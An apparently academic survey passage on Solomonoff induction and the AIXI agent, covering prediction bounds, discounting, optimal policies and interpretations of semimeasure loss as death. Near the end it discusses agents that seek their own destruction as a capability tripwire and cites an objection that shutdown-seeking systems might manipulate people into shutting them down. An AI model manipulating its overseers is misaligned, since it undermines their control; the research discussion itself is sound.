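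So the guarantee assumes that the world is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption is very weak, because every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg finds the claim that nature is computable hard to evaluate and looks for a justification that doesn't need it. Even without this assumption, M's total log loss on any sequence (the sum of −log₂ p over the symbols that appear) exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most a constant. M therefore does well whenever some computable predictor does, whatever the source of the data. For example, suppose a coin's bias is an incomputable number. Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), is computable and learns the bias, so M learns to forecast the coin too.

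This still leaves out rules that predict only some of the symbols, such as the rule that every bit appears twice (00 11 00 00 11). Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved in November 2026 that, even with normalised forecasts, the errors on the second bit of each pair can add up to infinity, although they tend to zero. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the known bound on it is exponential in the length of the rule's program.

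They also derive an odd result about the sunrise problem. Suppose that each day, before the sun rises, a black box prints one bit with no known connection to the sun. For some streams of these bits, the probability that the sun rises tomorrow still tends to 1, but the probability that it rises on every future day, calculated as the bits arrive, is zero. No computable source produces such a stream with positive probability.

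Bauwens and Kuznetsov's results are better for classification, where a predictor sees an input and must then give its label. Telling black-and-white films from colour films is easy, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be extremely complex, so Solomonoff's original bound is of little use. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of the squared errors on the labels grows only polynomially with the length of the classifier's program.

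*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gets a stronger result from a different predictor. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of programs that may consult it. Where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it may answer at random. With such an oracle, one can build a predictor that dominates a class of hypotheses, including hypotheses that use the predictor's own forecasts. One of these hypotheses is a rule that copies the predictor's forecast for the first bit of each pair and predicts with certainty that the second bit will repeat the first. The rule and the predictor can differ only on the second bits, so dominance limits the predictor's total error there to roughly the length of the rule times ln 2. This argument fails for ordinary M because M's forecasts are not lower semicomputable, so a hypothesis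 that copies them need not be in the mixture.

### Does the prior justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. M gives short programs more weight, but researchers disagree about whether this supports the principle or just assumes it.

Rathmanner and Hutter think that the universal prior M supports Occam's razor. They start by treating all input strings of some great length as equally likely, which expresses no preference for simplicity. A 10-bit program appears at the start of 1,024 times as many of these strings as a 20-bit program does, so it gets 1,024 times the weight. They call this "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". In his 2003 account of AIXI, Hutter instead starts from the razor as the key concept for solving induction and then looks for a way to formalise it.

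Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity matters to the theory. His earlier theorem showed that many other sources of random bits generate the same family of priors, so treating strings equally is only one of many ways to describe that family. More importantly, the convergence proof uses only dominance. Suppose we reversed the weights of the million simplest hypotheses in the mixture, so that the most complicated of them got the most weight. Every hypothesis would still have a positive weight, and the forecasts would still converge for every computable source.

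One reply is that the weights determine how fast we learn. The total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true source, so a larger w gives a better guarantee. Rathmanner and Hutter note that any other reasonable prior gives approximately the same bounds as the weights 2^(−K(μ)), or weaker ones. This gives simplicity a role, but the comparison holds only up to a constant, and reversing a million weights changes only constants. A prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to give nearly all of them very small weights, and which hypotheses get larger weights depends on the machine.

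The theorem guarantees fast learning if the true source has a short program, but allows about a million errors if the shortest program has a million bits. A preference for simplicity therefore leads to good predictions quickly only if the source is simple in the chosen machine's language, and the theorem doesn't show that this is likely.

Solomonoff suggested a more modest role for M, as a "gold standard" that practical methods should approximate. Sterkenburg replies that this advice rules out no computable predictor, since we can design a universal machine on which any given one counts as an approximation of M. Every predictor also favours data that have short descriptions in some code, so each has its own simplicity bias. Anyone who prefers one of these biases needs a reason to think it suits the data at hand, and the convergence theorem doesn't provide one.

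## How AIXI assigns a value to every history

Solomonoff's predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts, but the cleaning robot's percepts depend partly on its actions. Driving forward can lead to a bump, and vacuuming can lead the owner to press the button. To choose well, the robot needs a probability for each series of percepts given each series of actions it might take.

### Mixing environments instead of sequences

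The expression ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) denotes the probability that the environment ν produces the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. It is the product of the one-step probabilities. In one example environment, the sensor always shows "clear" and the owner presses the button with probability 0.7 after "vacuum" and 0.1 after any other action. Two presses in a row have probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the robot vacuums twice, and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 if it vacuums and then turns.

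The actions come after a double bar because the environment ν assigns them no probabilities. As Leike points out, ν is therefore not a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted sum of all the candidates. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the universal mixture as

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), summed over all lower semicomputable environments ν.

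Every weight w_ν is positive, and the weights add up to at most 1. Usually w_ν is 2^(−K(ν)). Like M, ξ can also be defined using coin tosses. It is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with e₁…eₜ when the machine is given random bits as its program and the agent's actions as a second input.

The agent learns by reweighting its hypotheses, as M does. After a history h, the weight of ν is w_ν · ν(h)/ξ(h), where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that ν and ξ assign to the percepts in h, given the actions in h. Hutter shows, by the same reasoning as for M, that ξ's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the true environment is computable. The convergence holds only for forecasts along the history that the agent's actions bring about.

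The limit on mistakes doesn't carry over so well. On a sequence with a 20-bit program, M makes at most 20 errors because each one at least halves M(x). But suppose a lock gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent enters the right 20-bit code and 0 otherwise. A wrong code rules out only itself, so an agent with no further information may enter 1,048,575 wrong codes before it finds the right one. Hutter uses an example of this kind to show that any general limit based only on the environment's complexity K must be of order 2^K, rather than K.

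### The formula from the inside out

Given a last step m that the agent cares about, AIXI's action at step t is

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · Σ(p) 2^(−|p|).

The symbol in parentheses after each operation shows what that operation ranges over, and γₖ is the discount for step k. Hutter gives the formula without discounts. If the agent has no last step, we let m grow without limit.

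The innermost sum covers the programs p that print e₁…eₘ when they read a₁…aₘ. These strings include the actual history up to now, so a program that would have printed a different past contributes nothing. The sum is the ξ-weight of the actual past followed by one complete possible future. The formula multiplies this weight by the total discounted reward in that future.

The operations to the left work backwards from the last step. Σ(eₘ) adds up the results for all possible last percepts, and max(aₘ) picks the last action with the highest total. The formula then does the same for step m − 1, and so on back to the present. Since each maximum sits inside the sums over earlier percepts, a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. The first operation is "argmax", which returns the action itself rather than its score.

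We would divide these scores by ξ(h), the weight of the history so far, to turn them into expected rewards. The formula can leave out this division because ξ(h) is the same for every action.

Hutter's formula also excludes any program that stops printing before step m, along with any rewards it printed earlier. Leike uses a version that weights each reward by the probability of reaching its step, so the early rewards still count. In this version, the value of a policy under ξ is the average of its values in the individual environments, weighted by each environment's weight given the history.

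### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever L always gives a reward of 0.6. Lever R either always gives 0 or always gives 1, and the agent doesn't know which. It assigns weight 2/3 to the first hypothesis and 1/3 to the second. For now, we don't discount rewards.

With n steps left, pulling L throughout earns 0.6n. If the agent tries R first, one pull settles the question. With probability 1/3 it gets a 1, stays with R and earns n in total. With probability 2/3 it gets a 0, switches to L and earns 0.6(n − 1). The expected totals are:

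| Steps left | L throughout | R first, then the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.53 |

With one or two steps left, the agent should pull L. With three, the two choices are equally good, and with four it should try R. Delaying the experiment doesn't help, because pulling L first and then making the best use of the remaining three steps also gives 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4.

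R is worth trying only because the agent can change course after the first reward. A fixed plan to pull R four times would earn 4/3 on average. AIXI's exploration comes entirely from the maxima inside the sums in its formula, which has no separate term for curiosity.

An agent that knew R's reward would earn 4 or 2.4 over four steps, depending on the lever, for an average of 2.93. An agent that has to find out expects 0.4 less, because it has a 2/3 probability of wasting one pull and losing 0.6. Leike proves that, in general, the best value under a mixture is never higher than the average of the best values in its component environments.

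Discounting has much the same effect as a limited number of steps. If the agent never stops and each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, trying R is better when γ is above 2/3. If γ is 1/2, the agent pulls L forever, and if R really pays 1, it forgoes 0.4 at every step, even though its beliefs about L are perfectly accurate throughout. In general, Leike shows that for any environment in the mixture and any policy, the value ξ gives the policy converges to the true value, with probability one, as the agent follows it. The agent may still never learn what it would have earned by behaving differently.

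### Every hypothesis prints a reward

Of everything a program computes, AIXI's formula uses only the percepts it prints. One program might simulate a flat with floor tiles and a cat, another might track particles, and a third might contain only a list of readings. None needs an object called "reward" or "owner", but each must print percepts, and every percept has a reward field.

This also makes the programs' forecasts comparable, because both predict the same field in the robot's input even though they share no objects. Suppose the program with tiles has weight 3/4 and predicts a press with probability 0.7, while the program with particles has weight 1/4 and predicts it with probability 0.4. The expected reward is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.625.

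The reward can be a function of the input instead of a separate number that someone sends. Hutter writes it as r(xₖ), where xₖ is the input at step k. The manufacturer could remove the button and give the robot a reward of 1 for "clear" and 0 for "dust" or "bump". This function is a table with three rows, and it covers every case because the sensor has only three possible readings, whatever the robot discovers about the flat.

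The designers have to define a reward for every input a program can produce. The robot with the button has six percepts, each encoded in three bits, but there are eight three-bit strings. A program that prints one of the two spare strings would produce an input without a defined reward. The designers can assign a reward to each spare string or use a machine whose output alphabet has exactly six symbols.

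### A percept that nobody expected

Suppose the agent with the two levers pulls R and receives 0.3. Both of its hypotheses gave this reward probability zero. Updating their weights would require dividing zero by zero, so the agent has no new weights and no forecast for the next pull. AIXI's formula leaves out this division, but leaving it out wouldn't help here. Every future would have weight zero and every action would score zero, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either lever.

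AIXI avoids this because ξ gives every history a positive probability. One of the environments in the mixture ignores the agent's actions and gives each percept the same probability at every step. If there are N possible percepts and this environment has weight w, then

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w · N^(−t) > 0

for all percepts e₁…eₜ and all actions a₁…aₜ. The divisor ξ(h) is therefore never zero. The proof is the same as the one for M, with a source of random percepts in place of the copying machine.

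As an example of what AIXI might do after the 0.3, suppose rewards can be any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, and consider just two of the programs that remain. In the first, R always gives 0.3, and the program's weight is 2^(−20). In the second, R gives one of the eleven possible rewards at random on each pull, and the program's weight is 2^(−22). The first program assigned the 0.3 probability 1 and the second assigned it 1/11, so the odds are now 44 to 1 in favour of the first. The expected reward from another pull of R is about 0.304, and L looks better.

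The full mixture contains infinitely many other programs consistent with the history, including some in which R gives a reward of 1 from the next pull onwards. The exact weights depend on the reference machine, but some set of weights always exists. The only requirement is that 0.3 is one of the possible rewards. If the designers had allowed only 0, 0.6 and 1, the input channel couldn't carry a 0.3.

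### Why a best action always exists

Positive probabilities give AIXI beliefs after every history. It also needs a finite value for each action and an action whose value is highest. Three conditions guarantee both:

- The sets of possible actions and percepts are finite.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- The discounts are non-negative and have a finite total.

Leike and Hutter conclude from these conditions that an optimal policy exists for every environment in the mixture and for ξ itself. They rely on a more general theorem, and Lattimore and Hutter proved an earlier form of it in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011). The three conditions also allow a short direct proof.

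Γₜ is the sum of the discounts from step t onwards. Any infinite sequence of rewards from step t has a discounted total between 0 and Γₜ. The value of a policy is an average of such totals, so it also lies between 0 and Γₜ. If some programs stop printing, the missing rewards can lower the value, but not below 0. Leike divides by Γₜ to put all values on a scale from 0 to 1.

We next count only the rewards up to some last step m. The robot has four actions and six percepts, so each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 24, and the total up to step m is finite. We can therefore work backwards from step m, at each step averaging over the six percepts for each action and taking the largest of the four averages. This gives every action at step t a best achievable value.

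As m increases, later rewards can only add to these values, and all the rewards after step m together can add at most Γₘ₊₁. Each action's value therefore rises towards a finite limit. Because there are only four actions, at least one has the highest limit.

We still have to check that a policy that always takes an action with the highest limit earns the value given by the limits. Suppose the agent follows this policy for n steps and then continues as well as possible. It loses nothing, since each action it took was the first step of a best continuation. If it keeps following the policy after those n steps, it can lose at most Γₜ₊ₙ. This holds for every n, and Γₜ₊ₙ shrinks to zero because the discounts have a finite sum, so the loss must be zero and the policy is optimal.

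When two actions tie, as they do with three steps left in the lever example, either is optimal. Strictly speaking, "AIXI" names any policy that is optimal under ξ.

### Streams that no program can produce

The proof doesn't depend on the environment that actually produces the percepts. It uses the input format, the discounts and ξ, and ξ(h) is positive for every finite history h. The robot has seen only a finite history at any step, so AIXI always has a value and a best action, even if the infinite stream of percepts is uncomputable, meaning that no program could produce it.

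These values may be useless as forecasts. An owner who somehow knew ξ exactly could press the button exactly when ξ assigned a press a probability below one half, like the sequence that always contradicts M. The expected reward for each minute would then be off by at least one half, forever. The owner's behaviour, like that sequence, is outside the mixture, so Leike's convergence theorem doesn't apply.

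AIXI still follows its formula against this owner. It averages over its hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It then receives a valid reward of 0 or 1. The value it calculated followed correctly from ξ, but had little to do with what the owner was about to do.

### What goes wrong without the conditions

Wyeth and Hutter give a simple case in which no policy is optimal. At each step the agent can wait or act. The first time it acts, at step t, it gets a reward of 1 − 1/t, and all other rewards are 0. Rewards are not discounted.

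Acting at step 10 gives a reward of 0.9, and acting at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step before acting always gives a higher reward, but an agent that never acts gets nothing. Every policy has a finite value, and these values come as close to 1 as we like, but no policy reaches 1.

The last part of the proof fails here. At each step, waiting looks best, since the agent can still get arbitrarily close to 1 afterwards. A policy that always does what looks best therefore waits forever and earns 0. Without discounting, two policies that agree for the first million steps can still differ in value by almost 1. Wyeth and Hutter express the missing property as continuity and show that it is enough for an optimal policy to exist, even with more general utility functions.

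Discounting restores the optimum. If a reward at step t is multiplied by 0.9ᵗ, acting at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 is worth about 0.405, 0.486, 0.492 and 0.472. The value keeps falling after step 5, so the agent should act at step 4.

Hutter describes a similar problem with an agent that can earn holidays. After s consecutive days of work, it can take s² days off, so 10 days of work earn 100 days of holiday. Its reward is 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of holiday. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 days and then take 100 off, for a total reward of 100. Repeatedly working for two days and taking four off would earn it only about 73. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first. As its lifetime goes to infinity, it works forever and its total reward is 0.

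Hutter notes that maximising the average reward per step doesn't work as an alternative to discounting, because the first thousand or million steps have no effect on an average over infinitely many. The agent could waste any finite period without lowering its score.

Discounts with a finite total are sufficient for an optimal policy, but not necessary. Lattimore and Hutter require only that, under every policy, the expected value of the rewards still to come goes to zero as time passes. An undiscounted agent meets this condition if the environment gives smaller and smaller rewards, for example at most 2^(−t) at step t. All preferences about timing can then be built into the environment's rewards. But AIXI's mixture includes environments that give a reward of 1 at every step forever, and without discounts their values would be infinite, so we would have to either exclude these environments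 or discount.

The other conditions also matter. If an agent can choose any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, there is no best choice even when it acts only once. If rewards can grow without limit, discounting may not keep the total finite. For example, a reward of 2ᵗ at step t with a discount of 2⁻ᵗ adds 1 at every step. The formula couldn't rank two actions that both had infinite value. A finite set of percepts keeps rewards from growing without limit because it contains only finitely many rewards.

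### Choosing the discount and the reward range

The existence proof works for any discounts with a finite total, so the designer has a lot of freedom in choosing how far ahead the agent looks. This choice affects how well the agent performs. For example, if each cycle is one move in a chess game and the agent is rewarded only for winning, an agent that looks one move ahead will play terribly. Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, though later work on bad reference machines showed that the choice of machine matters at least as much.

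Leike measures farsightedness by how many steps it takes to cover a given share of the remaining discount weight. For a share of one half, common choices give:

| Weight of the reward at step t | Steps that hold half the remaining weight |
|---|---|
| Equal up to a known last step, then 0 | Half of those left |
| 0.99ᵗ | 69, whatever the agent's age |
| 1/t² | About t |

The most common discount is geometric, such as 0.99ᵗ. It suits an agent that has a fixed chance of surviving each step, but it builds in a fixed time scale. With the quadratic discount 1/t², the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. Hutter compares this growing horizon to that of people, who at age k seldom plan for more than the next k years. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* adds that the quadratic discount works in arbitrary environments and leads to consistent policies.

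Hutter favoured weighting step t by 2^(−K(t)). These weights add up to at most 1 and make the agent's horizon grow faster than any computable function, but no program can compute them. Leike instead assumes a computable discount to study how hard AIXI is to approximate.

Even when every value exists, an agent's preferences may be inconsistent over time. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but a month later they prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. An agent can reverse its plans in the same way, depending on how it reweights future rewards at each step. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent sticks to its plans in every environment exactly when its weights at any later time are proportional to its original weights for the same steps. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting meets this condition. The quadratic discount also meets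 it because it gives each step a fixed weight based on its number, counted from the agent's first step.

If the agent in the waiting example has a window of two steps, it counts only the current reward and the next one at each step. At step 2 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next time, and waits. At step 3 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Every step has a best action and the agent always takes it, but that action is always to wait, so the agent never earns anything. Lattimore and Hutter use the same payoffs to illustrate this danger. They note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth in the same way, but that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

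The range of rewards makes less difference. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that a Bayesian agent with only two possible rewards can in the limit learn as well as one with any other set of rewards, although binary rewards can't represent the required information in every situation. For example, lever L could give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and 0 otherwise, instead of always giving 0.6. The expected reward would be the same, but the agent would need many pulls to learn what it could have learned from a single reward of 0.6.

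Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each of them, also leaves the optimal policies unchanged if percepts are certain to keep arriving. If percepts may stop, adding a constant changes how much the agent gains by making them continue.

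## What the reward amounts to when observations stop

Some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then stop. AIXI reads its reward from a field in each percept, so the input format doesn't guarantee a reward after the last one. AIXI then has to compare futures of different lengths.

AIXI still needs one number for each action. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate it, and they can recommend different actions.

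### Recursive and iterative value

The standard method defines the value at each step in terms of the value at the next step, so Leike calls it the recursive value function. If V(h) is the expected total of discounted rewards still to come after history h, then

V(h) = Σ(eₜ) ν(eₜ | h aₜ) · [γₜrₜ + V(h aₜeₜ)],

where aₜ is the action that the policy chooses and the sum runs over all possible percepts.

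Suppose that after "vacuum" an environment gives probability 0.5 to a percept with reward 1, 0.3 to a percept with reward 0, and 0.2 to no percept. The sum has a term for each of the two percepts but none for the case with no percept. The result is the same as if, with probability 0.2, the reward were 0 at this step and every later one. The designers don't have to specify this zero, because it follows from leaving out the term.

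Hutter's original formula counts only histories that reach a last step m. As m grows without limit, the formula gives the iterative value function, which excludes even the rewards the agent received before a history stopped early.

Leike gives an example of what can go wrong. An environment offers two actions at the first step. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives 0.01, and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The recursive value favours α. The iterative value of α is zero because no history that begins with α reaches step 2, so an agent that maximises iterative value chooses β and earns a hundredth as much. The agent would make the same choice if 0.01 were replaced with any smaller positive number.

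*On the Computability of AIXI* traces the iterative version to the search methods of game-playing programs, which look ahead to a fixed depth. The two versions agree whenever percepts are certain to continue, so they differ only for semimeasures.

The recursive version is also easier to approximate. With non-negative rewards, the recursive total never falls as we include more steps. The iterative total can fall when a program stops, so calculating it requires knowing which programs print forever. Leike proves that for every reference machine, some program can approximate a nearly optimal policy for the recursive value, meaning that its guesses eventually settle on the right actions. On some reference machines, no program can do this for the iterative value.

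### Missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent's policy chooses an action only after a percept, so if the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again. They consider this a natural definition of death. It can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because there is always a semimeasure that loses exactly those amounts.

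We could also model death as a state the agent can't leave, in which it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent for an agent that maximises value, provided the repeated percept has reward 0.

The proof adds a new percept, "dead", with reward 0. Wherever the environment's probabilities add up to less than 1, "dead" gets the difference. Once "dead" appears, it repeats with probability 1. This makes the environment an ordinary probability distribution. Histories without "dead" keep their old probabilities, and "dead" adds only zeros to the total, so every policy has the same value as before. An agent can therefore act as if death were worth 0 without having a concept of death.

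Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once, provided that no reward is negative and at least one action has a positive value. If every reward is negative, the agent takes such an action whenever it can, because death has a value of 0, which is higher than any sum of negative rewards. Moving the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best, tied with an endless run of zero rewards.

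These theorems cover only certain death. An agent with non-negative rewards may still risk death for a higher reward. Suppose a reward t steps from now is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ, and the agent can earn either 0.1 per step safely or 1 per step with a 1% chance each time that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The safe policy has an expected value of 0.1, and the risky one about 0.98.

### The perilous environment

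Wyeth and Hutter use a "perilous" environment to illustrate the recursive value. At each step the agent can take action 1, which gives a reward of 1, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2. But half the time the agent takes action 2, the environment ends before the percept arrives. The reward at step t is again discounted by 2⁻ᵗ, and these discounts add up to 1.

An agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1. If it always takes action 2, the reward at step t arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so the expected total is

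2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Action 1 is better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers action 2. The subtraction lowers the value of the first policy by 3 but that of the second by only 1, because the second policy loses the 3 only at steps the agent survives to reach.

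The preference changes well before the rewards become negative. If we subtract 1/2, both policies are worth 1/2. If we subtract 0.6, the rewards are 0.4 and 1.4, both still positive, but the agent prefers the action that kills it half the time. The agent's choice depends on how the rewards compare with zero, so a designer who shifts every reward by the same amount also changes how much the agent values survival.

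A designer can avoid this by including the "dead" percept explicitly and shifting its reward along with the others. If "dead" gives −3 at every step, always taking action 2 has value 2/3 − 3 = −7/3. This is less than −2, so the agent prefers action 1 again.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the dependence on the reward range could be useful, because an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Nobody would have to specify in advance which level of ability is dangerous. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and that it is hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

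*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) defends a related proposal to build AI systems that seek their own shutdown. It argues that developers could use reinforcement learning to give systems this goal, and that the goal could serve as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. It also responds to the objection that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down.

### What AIXI learns from surviving

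AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death from experience. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two hypotheses about the perilous environment. In the first, action 2 ends the environment half the time. In the second, action 2 never ends the environment and always gives its reward of 2.

Each time the agent takes action 2 and survives, the first hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the second. After ten survivals, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, under which the action is harmless. The agent then estimates its chance of dying at the next attempt as half of 1/1,025, or about 0.05%, although the actual risk is still 50% if the first hypothesis is true.

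Martin and colleagues prove more generally that in any computable environment, whatever the true risk of death, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero along its actual path. The proof applies Solomonoff's error bound to a risk-free, normalised version of the true environment. As AIXI survives, the true environment's weight relative to the normalised one never rises. The estimate never reaches zero, because the mixture always contains programs that stop right after the history so far.

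The paper attributes this to an observation selection effect. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment over the normalised one, and the agent can't learn from its own death.

AIXI still updates its beliefs correctly. Suppose we put equal numbers of agents in the two versions of the perilous environment and had them all take action 2 ten times. Only about one in 1,024 agents in the risky version would survive, so about 1,024 of every 1,025 survivors would be in the harmless version. The few survivors in the risky version would reasonably but falsely conclude that they were in the harmless one.

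AIXI learns this only about the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent at the edge of a cliff, where one action is always safe and the other is a fatal jump. If AIXI never jumps, it gets no evidence about jumping, because the hypotheses that disagree about the jump predict the same percepts for the safe action. It can become sure that it will survive while still believing that a jump would kill it. The treatment of missing probability can therefore affect AIXI's choices even late in its life, by determining which actions it never tries.

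### Missing probability as ignorance

The death interpretation treats each hypothesis as a literal account of how the percepts arise, like the machine in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) that may halt and leave a finite output. Wyeth and Hutter point out that we can also view the hypotheses as predictors. A program that goes into a loop after a thousand steps has stopped making predictions without predicting that the robot will be destroyed. The missing probability then represents ignorance about what comes next.

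Wyeth also argues, in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, that AIXI could model death as an event after which percepts continue. It would presumably expect its actions to have no effect once its actuators were destroyed. On this view, death and the end of a history can each occur without the other.

If missing probability means ignorance, a semimeasure gives only a minimum probability for each event. In the toy machine with four programs, the 1/8 lost after the first 0 could belong to either continuation, so the probability of 00 could be anything from 1/2 to 5/8. After a first 0, the probability of another 0 therefore lies between 4/7 and 5/7. Solomonoff's normalisation sets this probability to 2/3.

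The set of all ordinary probability distributions that respect these minimums is a credal set. In effect, each distribution in it takes the probability that a history stops and divides it among that history's infinite continuations. An agent that uses a credal set needs a rule for choosing among actions whose expected values depend on the distribution. One rule is to take the action whose lowest expected value is highest. In a 2022 interview on AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning with credal sets, compared this to playing against an adversary who picks the distribution.

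Wyeth and Hutter calculate this lowest expected value with the Choquet integral. For a non-negative total reward R, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(R ≥ b) db.

For an ordinary probability distribution, this is just the expected value of R. For a semimeasure, if a history stops, it counts towards ν(R ≥ b) only if every possible continuation would bring the total to at least b.

Suppose an agent in the perilous environment always takes action 2, and the only legal rewards are 1 and 2. The total is at least 1 whatever happens, because even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step. Levels of b from 0 to 1 therefore contribute 1 to the integral. With probability 1/2 the agent survives the first step, which raises the guaranteed total to 1.5. Levels from 1 to 1.5 therefore contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With probability 1/4 it also survives the second step, and the guaranteed total rises to 1.75, which contributes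 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Continuing in this way gives

1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

Always taking action 1 is still worth 1, so the agent now prefers action 2. The value of action 2 was only 2/3 under the standard definition because that definition assigns the lost steps a reward of 0, which isn't a legal reward in this environment.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards and the smallest is 0. The worst continuation is then a reward of 0 at every step. The cleaning robot with the button meets these conditions, so an agent that interprets missing probability as death and one that assumes the worst would control the robot in the same way.

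The Choquet value also handles shifts of the reward scale better. If we subtract 3 from both rewards in the perilous environment, the worst continuation also gets worse by 3 per step, so the value of both policies falls by exactly 3 and the agent still prefers action 2. But the result depends on which rewards are legal. If the designers add 0 to the original list of legal rewards, the value of action 2 falls from 4/3 to 2/3 and the agent switches to action 1, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

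### Approximating the value from below

Wyeth and Hutter extend the Choquet value to utility functions that score whole histories. If the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure is also lower semicomputable, then the value is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate it with estimates that never decrease. The same is true of the value of the best policy.

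This works because the guaranteed minimum never falls as a history gets longer. The minimum over all continuations of a ten-step history is at most the minimum over all continuations of any eleven-step history that extends it. We can therefore start with the guarantees for short histories and add the gains from longer ones as we find them.

If we instead assign our own utilities to histories that stop, we need the semimeasure loss, which is the probability that a history stops at a given point. This loss is the difference between two numbers. We can approximate each number from below, but the estimate of their difference can go up or down. Negative rewards cause the same problem under the death interpretation, because stopping is then better than the worst continuation.

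The improvement is limited because the agent updates on a history by dividing by its estimated probability, which generally destroys lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve on Leike's approximations to AIXI, because those need only estimates that eventually converge.

### Choosing between the interpretations

We can also normalise the perilous environment. Action 2 then always gives its reward of 2, because normalisation transfers the probability of stopping to the only percept that can follow. The four methods give these values:

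| Method | Rewards 1 and 2: action 1 | Rewards 1 and 2: action 2 | Rewards −2 and −1: action 1 | Rewards −2 and −1: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive (death) | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Iterative | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Choquet (worst case) | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Normalised | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The first two methods favour action 1 with the original rewards but action 2 with the shifted rewards, while the other two favour action 2 in both cases. The iterative method has few advantages, since it leaves out rewards that the agent has received and is harder to approximate.

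The death interpretation makes sense if the environment can end and the designers accept valuing that at zero. The perilous environment is defined so that both conditions hold. AIXI's mixture, though, contains silent programs because no algorithm can remove them, and their weights need not reflect any physical danger. For example, programs that stop after a round number of steps, such as a million, tend to get more weight, but there is no reason to think the millionth step is more dangerous. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match the chance of death, and Wyeth repeats in *AIXI with general utility functions* that the interpretation lacks sufficient justification.

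Treating the missing probability as ignorance avoids this assumption, but Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. In the perilous environment with rewards 1 and 2, the value of action 2 could be anything from 4/3 to 2, depending on how we fill in the missing steps. An optimist would use 2, which is also the normalised value. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation rather than assuming the worst.

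*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) calls Solomonoff's normalisation the most attractive choice philosophically and technically, though not the only one. The normalised prior keeps M's dominance, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out, so normalising does not make pure prediction less accurate. Leike adds that it can help agents that seek information, because with an unnormalised prior they can mistake the probability of stopping for something to learn. Neth argues, however, that normalising makes it harder to defend Solomonoff's method by appealing to computable approximations.

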